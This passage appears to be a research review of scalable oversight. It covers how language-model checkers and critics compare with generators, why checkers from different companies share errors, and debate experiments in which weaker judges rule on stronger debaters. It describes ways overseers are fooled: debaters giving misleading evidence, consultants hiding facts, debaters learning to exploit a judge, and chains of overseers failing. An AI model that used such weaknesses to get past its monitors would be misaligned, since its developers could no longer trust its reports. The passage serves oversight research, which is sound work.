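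When Davidson and colleagues rewrote the training sentences so that each question had a new answer, the models began to give the new answer but continued to accept the old one. Such a model is poor at checking anyone else's out-of-date claims. If it accepts the old and new answers equally often, it is in the same position as the checkers in the table whose gap is zero.

Davidson and colleagues tested whether commercial models behave similarly, using facts that get different amounts of publicity: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the correct score half the time. It accepted the correct score 80 per cent of the time and rejected a false one 88 per cent of the time. Suppose two people disagree about a score and one of them is right. If the model's verdicts on the two scores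 are independent, it will accept only the true score in 70 per cent of cases and only the false one in 2.4 per cent.

Such comparisons can exaggerate the difference, because someone who tosses a coin will judge half of all statements correctly but will almost never guess a basketball score. Suppose a model knows 45 per cent of the facts and tosses a coin to judge statements about the rest. It will produce 45 per cent of the answers and judge 72.5 per cent of the statements correctly. Averaged over the three kinds of record, GPT 5.4 produced 45 per cent and judged 73 per cent correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 65 per cent and judged 83 per cent correctly, while knowing 65 per cent and tossing a coin for the rest would give 82.5. These averages are therefore no evidence that the models recognise facts they can't produce.

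The 2013 basketball scores are better evidence, because GPT 5.4 judged 84 per cent of those statements correctly, compared with the 75 per cent predicted by coin-tossing. The invented facts are better evidence still, because the models recognised them at a rate above chance when they could produce almost none of them.

Davidson and colleagues think that Song and colleagues found no gap on Natural Questions because the models had seen those facts often enough to recall them as well as they could recognise them. This can't be the whole explanation, because even the largest Qwen-2 model got most of the questions wrong. It may have seen some facts often enough to recall and recognise them, and others too rarely to do either.

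The two groups also measured different things. Song and colleagues filtered a model's own answers, whereas Davidson and colleagues supplied the false statements themselves. For basketball, they changed the true score by up to ten points. A model's own wrong answer may be harder for it to reject than a score altered at random, because the model already rated that answer as likely. Davidson and colleagues didn't test whether GPT 5.4 can reject its own wrong scores as reliably as the altered ones. If it can, filtering would raise its accuracy on the 2013 games from 50 to 87 per cent.

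Raising GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium increased the share of true statements it accepted from 82 to 90 per cent, but it also increased the share of false statements it accepted from 36 to 39 per cent. The ratio of the two rates stayed at about 2.3, so a filter based on the model's verdicts would be hardly any better.

### Checkers from different companies

An obvious remedy for shared errors is to use a checker from another developer. Davidson and colleagues compared GPT 5.4 with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and counted how often both accepted the same false statement. The last column shows how often this would have happened if their errors had been independent:

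| Type of record | Both accepted a false statement | Expected from independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 closing values | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| Basketball scores | 17.2% | 7.5% |
| Lottery numbers | 40.2% | 29.1% |

If a developer requires both models to approve a closing value and multiplies their error rates to estimate the risk, they will expect fewer than one false value in 100 to get through, but three will. The models' errors may overlap because both learned the same falsehood, or because some records are obscure enough to be difficult for any model. Either way, the developer will be overconfident. The second model still removes some errors, and it is more useful on share prices than on lottery numbers, where both models are often wrong.

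Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, cite a finding by Lu and colleagues that checking helps less the more alike the generator and checker are. They therefore trained three small models from Google, Meta and Alibaba together. The models answered each question in turn, and each could read the earlier answers. The last answer served as the reference, and they trained each earlier model harder on questions where its answer did little to predict that reference.

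Average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points, and the average generation-verification gap shrank by 26 to 40 per cent. The smaller gap is an improvement here because the models had become better at producing answers they could previously only recognise. But the models did not have the true answers, so a mistake that all three models made would have gone into the reference.

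### The generative AI paradox

Some earlier evidence seemed to show that models are better at producing answers than at judging them. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people on 13 language tasks, such as continuing a conversation or summarising an article. Each task had a written version and a multiple-choice version. On ten of the 13 tasks, at least one model was better than people at writing and worse than people at choosing.

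The models also often made mistakes about text they had just written. In one case, GPT-4 wrote a story about friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design.

But West and colleagues' paradox is about how models compare with people. They hypothesize that someone who writes as well as a model will understand such writing considerably better than the model does. This doesn't imply that a model judges worse than it writes. In their tests with images, models chose the right picture more often than an image generator drew one. So a language model may gain by checking its own answers, as Song and colleagues' larger models did on mathematics, and still be a worse judge than a person who writes equally well.

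The most important result for oversight is that GPT-4 chose the correct summary from the list every time when the wrong ones were about something else, but only 19 per cent of the time when they were subtly wrong. People remained consistently accurate. GPT-4 is long out of date and the exact figure no longer matters much, but Song and colleagues later found a similar pattern with other models. When they paired generators and checkers of different sizes, enlarging only the checker increased the gain from checking, while enlarging only the generator reduced it because the generator's mistakes became harder to detect. A gain was not guaranteed when a small model checked a large one.

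### Learning to check without learning to find

If the same network both writes answers and scores them, it might seem that it could learn to score correct answers highly only by learning to write them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that this is wrong. They study a common way of using a language model as its own reward model, in which an answer's score depends on how much more likely the model has become to write it since training began:

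r(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

In this formula, x is the question, y is the answer, π is the probability that the trained model writes that answer, π₀ is that probability before training, and β is a fixed positive number. Raising an answer's score therefore always makes the model more likely to write it. Some researchers had suggested that this was why such scorers often perform worse than separate reward models. On a task where finding an answer is harder than checking one, the scorers would have to learn to find answers as well as check them.

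Suppose the untrained model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing a correct answer. Training then makes every correct answer ten times as likely and leaves the probabilities of wrong answers almost unchanged. The model now scores every correct answer about β ln 10 above every wrong one, but its chance of writing a correct answer is still only ten in a trillion. More generally, by the theorem, a model can score all correct answers at least δ above all wrong ones even if training multiplies its chance of writing a correct answer by at most e^(δ/β).

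The theorem shows that such a scorer can exist, but not that training will produce one. Razin and colleagues therefore tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Finding one is NP-hard, but checking one is easy. They trained a language model with a billion parameters on pairs of routes, only one of which was a Hamiltonian cycle. On networks it hadn't seen, it gave the real cycle the higher score 99.3 per cent of the time. When asked to write a cycle, it never produced a correct one, even for the networks in its training data. A separate reward model, which only scores routes, was slightly less accurate, at 98.0 per cent.

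So a checker doesn't have to be a good finder, even when the same network does both jobs. But training the checker required a label for the correct route in every pair. A simple program can label correct answers for Hamiltonian cycles, but not for economic policy or most alignment research.

Scorers of this kind had a different weakness. Razin and colleagues trained them on UltraFeedback, a collection of preferences between pairs of answers, and then paraphrased or translated the test answers. The scorers often did worse than separate reward models because they relied more on the particular words in an answer. A learned checker can thus pass its tests and then misjudge the same content when it is worded differently.

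### Critiques as witnesses

If a checker says which fact a summary gets wrong, a reader can look that fact up. A critique is therefore a witness, and somebody has to find it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models at OpenAI to do this alongside two other tasks. The models learned to:

- generate an answer;
- discriminate, by saying whether an answer has a flaw;
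- critique an answer, by describing a flaw in it.

In one test, on satisfiability, a critique names a clause that the proposed assignment fails to satisfy. Most of the work was on summaries of stories and articles. Some people wrote summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw, and others looked for it. Readers given up to eight critiques from a model found the hidden flaw 45 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent without help. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71 per cent of the assisted readers' criticisms to be valid, and 73 per cent of the criticisms readers made alone, so the help didn't simply lead readers to accept bad complaints.

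Saunders and colleagues then compared the three abilities. If a model discriminates better than it generates, it can improve its output by discarding answers it judges flawed. If it discriminates better than it critiques, it detects flaws that it can't or doesn't describe. Suppose it recognises 80 of 100 bad summaries but can point to a real flaw in only 60. A reader who relies on its critiques has no real flaw to check in the other 20 it recognised.

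Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even of their own answers, although those answers were also harder to fault. But they found no clear sign that the ability to critique was catching up with the ability to discriminate. The larger models apparently still had relevant knowledge that they didn't put into words. In a debate, such unstated knowledge doesn't help the honest side, because the judge can't confirm a flaw that nobody describes. These models are old, so the result doesn't show how large the gap is now.

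A critique can also be false. If a grader is rewarded only for giving the right mark, it may learn to mark down a bad proof for a mistake that isn't there. The AI company DeepSeek addressed this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), its paper on a model that writes mathematical proofs. A verifier model reads each proof, lists the problems it finds and gives a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1. Another step, called meta-verification, then checks whether those problems are in the proof and whether they justify the mark. Checking a reported problem should be easier than searching the whole proof for one.

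When DeepSeek made meta-verification part of the verifier's reward, the average quality score of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, and its grades for proofs remained just as accurate. But the meta-verifier itself supplied those quality scores, so they can't reveal mistakes it tends to overlook. The model that writes the proofs also assesses its own work, and it gets a higher reward for identifying a mistake than for claiming that a faulty proof is correct.

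DeepSeek's system grades new proofs without human help by collecting many critiques of each proof and checking whether the problems they report are real, a step called meta-verification. If no reported problem is confirmed, the proof counts as correct. But the critiques all come from one verifier, so collecting more of them won't catch a kind of flaw that the verifier never notices.

### When a learned checker helps

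If an exact program can do the checking, a developer should normally use it. The smaller models found the 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles difficult to check only because they had to do it in words. When no exact program can do the checking, the generator must sometimes produce a good answer, and the checker must be more likely to accept a good answer than a bad one from that generator. Testing the checker on random mistakes, or on a weaker generator's mistakes, can make it look much better than it is.

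Selection also makes the remaining mistakes harder to catch. Song and colleagues ran knockout tournaments in which a model compared answers in pairs and the winners advanced. The gain generally shrank with each round, because a wrong answer that gets far is likely to be one the checker prefers. Training on a checker's verdicts applies far more selection than a tournament with a few rounds.

Combining checks helps if they fail on different answers, which can happen even when one model does all the checking. Song and colleagues had the smaller Qwen-2 models check answers in different ways. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version, filtering by the probability it gave to the word "Correct" gained 5.3 points, filtering by a mark out of 10 gained 2.8, and keeping only the answers that passed both checks gained 7.7. For the largest version, three methods gained between 2.1 and 2.5 points separately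 and 3.7 together. Combining the checks still could not reject a misconception that all of them shared.

The most serious difficulty for oversight is that the formula for the gap includes J, the average true score, so researchers can measure the gap only on questions whose answers somebody already knows. To rely on a learned checker for alignment research, an overseer would have to assume that the acceptance rates she measured on known questions also apply to unknown ones. Suppose she measured rates of 80 per cent for correct answers and 30 per cent for wrong ones, but on the new work the checker accepts 80 per cent of both. She would see the approval rate rise from 50 to 80 per cent and conclude from her measurements that every answer was now correct, when 60 per cent of them could still be wrong.

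## Experiments with judges weaker than the debaters

Researchers can likewise test debate only on questions whose answers they know. They also have to give the debaters some advantage over the judge, either by hiding something the debaters have seen or by choosing a judge who sees everything but is less capable. Hiding information is much easier to arrange, and the early experiments relied on it. But a judge who hasn't read a document is in a different position from one who has read it and can't follow it.

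### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues began with debates about a handwritten digit that was hidden from the judge. Two debaters saw the digit, and each claimed that it was a different number, one of them truthfully. They took turns revealing single points of the pen stroke, four or six in total. The judge, a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few random points, picked whichever claimed digit it rated more highly. The debaters couldn't lie about a point, but they could choose points that gave a misleading impression.

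A search program played both sides. It tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge as often as it liked. The judge's accuracy was:

| Condition | 4 points | 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, random points | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate, liar wins if the judge picks any wrong digit | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate, liar must keep to one claim | 85.2% | 88.9% |

The last row reports a more demanding test than a single choice between two digits, because Irving and colleagues played each image against all nine possible lies and gave the liar the win if any of them worked. The liar still did much worse after committing to a claim, because it could no longer change the claim to fit the points already shown. Cross-examination helps for much the same reason.

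Many of the successful lies worked because the rules let debaters reveal only points with ink. The liar could easily persuade the judge that a 5 was an 8, or that a 4 was a 9. The honest debater knew exactly what was wrong but couldn't show it, because that required revealing a blank point, such as one where an 8 would have ink and a 5 doesn't.

The experiment had no consultancy condition, in which one debater argues unopposed for an assigned answer. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from an honest player choosing more informative points than chance would, rather than from the contest between the players. Irving and colleagues also played an informal version with people, who argued about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog and could each reveal one pixel. They found it extremely difficult to lie, but left a formal test for later. They acknowledged that the main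 compromise in both games was replacing "thinks better" with "knows more".

### Stories the judge has not read

Later experiments hid a short story from the judge. Most used QuALITY, a set of difficult reading-comprehension questions. In two experiments in 2022, Parrish and colleagues let judges see the story briefly and then read one or two turns of debate. Reading the debate did not help the judges answer the questions.

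A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a different result with judges who never saw the story. The 19 participants, 12 of them students on New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The stories were science fiction, so general knowledge was almost useless, and in 91 per cent of debates the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45 and 55 per cent. Without the debate, a judge would therefore have been right about half the time.

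In each round a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations from the story. Software highlighted each quotation that matched the text word for word. The judge could accept a highlighted quotation as a premise without having read the story, although she couldn't see what came just before or after it. A single round could reveal at most about 1.8 per cent of an average story. The judge decided when to stop, and each extra round lowered her score slightly, so she had a reason to continue only if she expected to learn something.

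Judges were right in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies. The debates were about a third shorter. In the consultancies, the expert had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the expert would have scored 50 per cent.

In 46 per cent of the debates that the judge got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, despite having access to the whole story. That is about seven in every 100 debates. Michael and colleagues expect more skilled debaters to make fewer such mistakes. In consultancy, they attribute 52 per cent of errors to an expert who obscured the relevant evidence, a problem that more skilled experts would make worse. With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, they found no difference between debate and consultancy. They added the consultancy and GPT-4 conditions partway through the study, so the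 comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists the reasons that Michael and colleagues gave for disagreeing with Parrish's team. In the debates Michael's team ran, the judge could ask questions and decide when to stop, and the gap in knowledge between her and the debaters was larger because she couldn't read the story. If the last reason is right, debate helped more because the judge knew less.

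Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had language models debate the same kind of story, again hidden from the judge. Debate helped both human judges and weaker models, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge can read the passage. So some of the benefit must come from debaters finding the right sentences for the judge, rather than from better checking.

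### When the judge can see the whole question

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images. In these tasks nobody hid anything from the judge, which was only a less capable model than the debaters. Debate did better than consultancy, but by a smaller margin than on the stories hidden from the judge.

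The comparison with a judge working alone was less favourable. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate offered little benefit over letting the judge answer directly, and it could reduce accuracy when the judge was either much weaker than the debaters or the same model. Developers mostly train language models to answer questions, and Kenton and colleagues suggest that judging a debate may be too different from that training.

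A second difficulty is that consultancy may be easy to beat if the consultant has to argue for a wrong answer half the time. A real developer would have a model that usually gives the answer it thinks best, and would want to know whether adding an opponent improves on that.

### A critic who is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues tested that more realistic comparison. One model, the proposer, writes a solution and defends it. In debate, a critic reads the solution and decides for itself whether to agree, and the judge then rules on whether the solution is correct. Consultancy works the same way but has no critic. In two further conditions, the judge sees only the solution, or the solution and the critic's first statement.

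They used 976 programming problems and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. Hidden tests or a hidden grid settle whether each solution is right. The debaters solved between 60 and 74 per cent of the tasks. The judges solved between 52 and 65 per cent of the programming problems, but on the puzzles Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 only 28.8 per cent. The judges' verdicts were correct this often:

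| Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Critic's first statement | Full debate | Critic's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 76% | 81% | 91% | 92% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 63% | 70% | 80% | 81% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 78% | 80% | 89% | 88% | 89% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B (code) | 83% | 82% | 82% | 83% | 80% |
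| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B (code) | 75% | 76% | 77% | 78% | 76% |

In the top three rows, debate beat both consultancy and the judge alone. In the other two it made almost no difference, because a judge can't gain much from a critic who is little or no better at spotting mistakes. The first and last columns show that the critics in the top three rows were 11 to 15 points more accurate than the judge alone, whereas the gpt-oss critic was less accurate than its judge and the smaller Qwen critic was barely better.

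Elasky and colleagues also tried to predict the results from each debater's generation-verification gap, meaning how much better it was at checking solutions than at producing them. All five debaters were better at checking, including the two whose judges gained nothing. So a large gap in one model doesn't guarantee that the model can help another.

The main measure is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions. A judge who approved everything the larger Qwen model wrote would be 74 per cent accurate but would score only 0.42, because it would never catch a mistake. Judges scored 0.14 higher with debate than with consultancy for the Gemini and larger Qwen pairs, and 0.16 higher for the Claude pair. The 95 per cent intervals for the puzzles are wide (0.06 to 0.23 for Gemini) because there were only 120 puzzles. For the two pairs without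 a clear gain, the study could reliably have detected an improvement of about 0.03 to 0.05, so a smaller one remains possible.

When Gemini 3 Flash saw only the solution, 79 per cent of the solutions it approved were correct. In consultancy, where it also heard the proposer's defence, it was more accurate overall, but only 77 per cent of its approvals were correct, because it approved nearly all the correct solutions and also more of the incorrect ones. With a full debate, 88 per cent of its approvals were correct. In training, approval earns reward, so a consultant could improve the judge's accuracy while making the reward slightly less reliable.

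### What the judge did with a witness

One of the programming problems asks for a tree, a branching network, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a requested total. The proposer's program rejected a total only if it was smaller than the number of points, but the true minimum is higher. With three points, the smallest possible total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, yet the program would accept a request for 3. Judging alone, Qwen3.5-35B worked through the examples in the problem and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the wrong minimum, the judge derived the correct one itself, tried a new case and rejected the program. Debate is supposed to divide the work this way, with the critic finding the error and the judge checking it.

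The same division of labour failed with gpt-oss. A program printed 4 for the input 0, where the right output was 1, and the critic named that input. The judge wrote out a table of test cases in which the program had a special rule for 0, though no such rule existed, and approved the program with 99 per cent confidence. Running the code on that input would have shown the error, but the judge only traced the code in words.

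Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review samples of the verdicts and note whether the judge had done any checking of its own. Among correct verdicts by gpt-oss-20B, the share that involved such checking fell from 82 per cent in consultancy to 31 per cent in debate. The judges that benefited from debate checked at least 91 per cent of the time when a critic was present, so a critic helps only a judge that checks for itself. No person verified a sample of these reviews, but one reviewer's habits are unlikely to explain so large a drop.

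Rebuttals added almost nothing. For the three pairs that gained from debate, the judge gave the same verdict after the critic's first statement as after the full debate in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. A second consultant, who wrote and defended a separate solution, didn't help either. One independent check supplied nearly all of the benefit, at least when the verdicts weren't used for training. This fits poorly with the theory of debate, in which longer debates let the judge settle harder questions, but these debates were not the recursive kind, which narrow the dispute to one small sub-claim.

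### How much depends on the judge

The size of the gain was sensitive to details of the judge. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge's instructions told it to be suspicious of the proposer and to construct its own test before deciding. Removing those instructions halved the advantage of debate. Replacing the judge with a model as large as the debaters reduced it further. The macro-F1 scores were:

| Judge and instructions | Solution only | Consultancy | Full debate |
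|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller judge, suspicious | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Smaller judge, plain | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Larger judge, suspicious | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Larger judge, plain | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Debate scored about the same every time, but the judge's scores without debate changed. In the last row, debate's remaining advantage of 0.02 over consultancy could easily be chance. For this pair, the 0.07 in the second row seems a fairer estimate than the headline 0.14. Plain instructions are not always better, though. They lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because it more often failed to give its verdict in a readable form.

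Five pairs of models are also too few to establish a rule about when debate works, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. They needed tasks with reliable answers, which were scarce. In their earlier debates on BigCodeBench, a popular set of programming tasks, the judge seemed to approve 90 per cent of wrong solutions, compared with 30 per cent without a debate. They traced this to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions, and an automated review then flagged problems in 57 per cent of the 1,140 tasks. They left out mathematics for a related reason. In one trial debate the final answer was right, but the critic had accepted the crucial step without checking it, so a score based on the answer would have credited the critic with a check it hadn't made.

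### People and models reading the same kind of debate

Carro and colleagues tested people as well as models. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical subjects such as supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and images of black holes. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Across five experiments, 507 people each judged one session.

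These judges lacked specialist knowledge, and the debaters had no verified quotations to offer them. Participants had instructions not to look anything up, so the judges could only check whether an argument made sense and fitted what they already knew. In one debate, a debater claimed that the United States had never banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, since no such aircraft worked reliably. The opponent mentioned Concorde. A judge who remembered Concorde could decide between them, but one who had never heard of it could only compare two confident accounts.

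The table gives the judges' accuracy before and after the session. The models in it received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Session | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (92) | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| People (80) | Consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 93% | 96% |
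| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Debate | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | Debate | 86% | 85% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72% | 48% |

Among the 92 people who read a debate, 19 changed from the false statement to the true one and four changed the other way. Consultancy moved 16 people towards the truth and 18 away from it, but still raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The final accuracy is less impressive. Of the 92 judges, 53 were right, and coin tosses would do at least that well about 9 per cent of the time. The debate group had also started well below chance, so some rise was likely even if people had just guessed again. The evidence is better with the inclusion of another 232 people, who read a debate and gave a verdict before discussing it with others. Across all 324, accuracy rose from 48 to 59 per cent, which is very unlikely to be luck.

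It is harder to say whether debate beats consultancy when the judges are people. The final accuracies differ by about nine percentage points, but with groups of 92 and 80, the 95 per cent interval for that difference runs from roughly −6 to +24. The difference in how much the two groups' accuracy changed is larger and more convincing, although it depends partly on the debate group's low starting accuracy.

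Carro and colleagues also grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and took a majority vote. Accuracy after the debate was 62.5 per cent, or 65 per cent when more confident votes counted for more. This is about what one would expect from three people who are each right 60 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes. Letting people talk to each other after the debate did not improve accuracy.

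### Are the weaker models really worse judges?

The title of Carro and colleagues' paper says that weaker AI models do not correct their judgements through debate, but the table supports a narrower conclusion. GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and all five commercial models finished far ahead of the people. The models already knew most of the facts, so a debate could teach them little and had many chances to mislead them. By contrast, Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, began with a fair amount of knowledge and ended no better than chance.

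Carro and colleagues imitated mistaken judges by instructing the models to hold a general belief, which was true for half the judges and false for the rest. After a debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50 to 60 per cent and GPT-4o's from 54 to 61 per cent, while that of the other three commercial models hardly changed. But a model told to believe something false may still know the right answer and just be following its instructions, which also told it to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough. Carro and colleagues recognise that the judges may have found these instructions contradictory.

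The study compared debate with consultancy for only one model judge, Claude Sonnet 4. Debate didn't clearly beat consultancy for that judge, but the study doesn't show whether the same is true for the other model judges. Experts also did not check the 100 pairs of statements.

The two 2026 studies agree more than their titles suggest. Gemini 3 Flash was a judge in both. Debate made it far more accurate on puzzles it could rarely solve and made little difference on facts it mostly knew. For debate to help, a debater has to supply something the judge lacks and can use. Carro and colleagues explain their own results in nearly the same way. But they also tested human judges, while Elasky and colleagues tested only models, so these studies don't show whether people would benefit from a critic on tasks as hard as ARC-AGI-2.

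### Training on the verdicts

The experiments described so far measured verdicts on fixed debaters. Training the debaters could make those verdicts better or worse, since the debaters would learn what the judge rewards. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* found that training made the judge more accurate on hidden stories. More recent results are mixed. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker model as judge made answers to mathematical questions more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. They also cite Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), whose *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found that debate reduced such exploitation compared with ordinary training on a model's feedback. These results bear more directly on oversight than comparisons of fixed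 debaters do, because a developer who relies on debate will be training against the judge.

### A larger gap and a chain of overseers

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight changes as the overseen system becomes stronger. They used four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a contest to hide or detect malicious code, and a war game. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. A player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to win about one game in 11.

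They also studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Elasky and colleagues report that debate had the highest success rate of the four games for a given difference in Elo ratings, but that success rates fell in all four as the overseen system grew stronger.

The Elo formula shows when such a chain can help. Suppose an overseer is 400 points weaker than the system, the game gives neither side an advantage, and every step in a chain has to succeed. Direct oversight then succeeds 9 per cent of the time. A single step of 200 points succeeds 24 per cent of the time, so a chain of two such steps succeeds only about 6 per cent of the time, which is worse than direct oversight.

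Now suppose that checking is easy enough to be worth 300 points to the overseer. The chances become:

| Steps | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 64% | 41% |
| 3 | 72% | 38% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |

Two steps are best, and adding more lowers the chain's success rate. If the system is 800 points stronger, even the best chain succeeds only about 17 per cent of the time. So in this example stacking overseers helps only because checking is easier than deceiving, and success still falls as the gap grows. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful for a chain of similar models.

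### Missing information and missing skill

When QuALITY was built, every reader with unlimited time answered the hard questions correctly. A judge who got one wrong in a debate could therefore probably have answered it by reading the story. She lacked the text, and the debaters found the useful parts for her. The judge in the digit game also lacked information, since it saw six points instead of the whole image. Carro and colleagues' human judges mostly lacked facts. These experiments are good evidence that opposed debaters can bring out useful information, especially when the judge can verify it, but they are poor evidence about a judge who has all the information and still can't see what is wrong.

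Elasky and colleagues' puzzles are a much better test of the difference between checking and finding. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, saw everything that the proposer saw but could solve only one puzzle in eight. Given only the puzzle and a proposed solution, it accepted 83 per cent of the correct solutions and 36 per cent of the wrong ones. After a debate, it accepted all of the correct ones and 22 per cent of the wrong ones. A stronger model's help therefore made it better at checking answers that it could seldom have found. Kenton and colleagues' tasks without hidden text also test skill, but their results are weaker.

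None of these experiments deliberately made it hard for an honest debater to find the flaw. The search program in the digit game could try thousands of moves, and Michael and colleagues' debaters could read the whole story. Claude Opus 4.5 knew which of Carro and colleagues' statements it had to attack and probably knew the facts as well. Honest debaters still sometimes missed errors. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the critics endorsed between 22 and 53 per cent of the wrong solutions, depending on the models, which left the judge no objection to check. Those critics had mostly failed to notice that the solution was wrong, whereas in the physics debates of 2019, people knew that a conclusion was false and still couldn't say which step had failed. None of the later experiments put a debater in that position.
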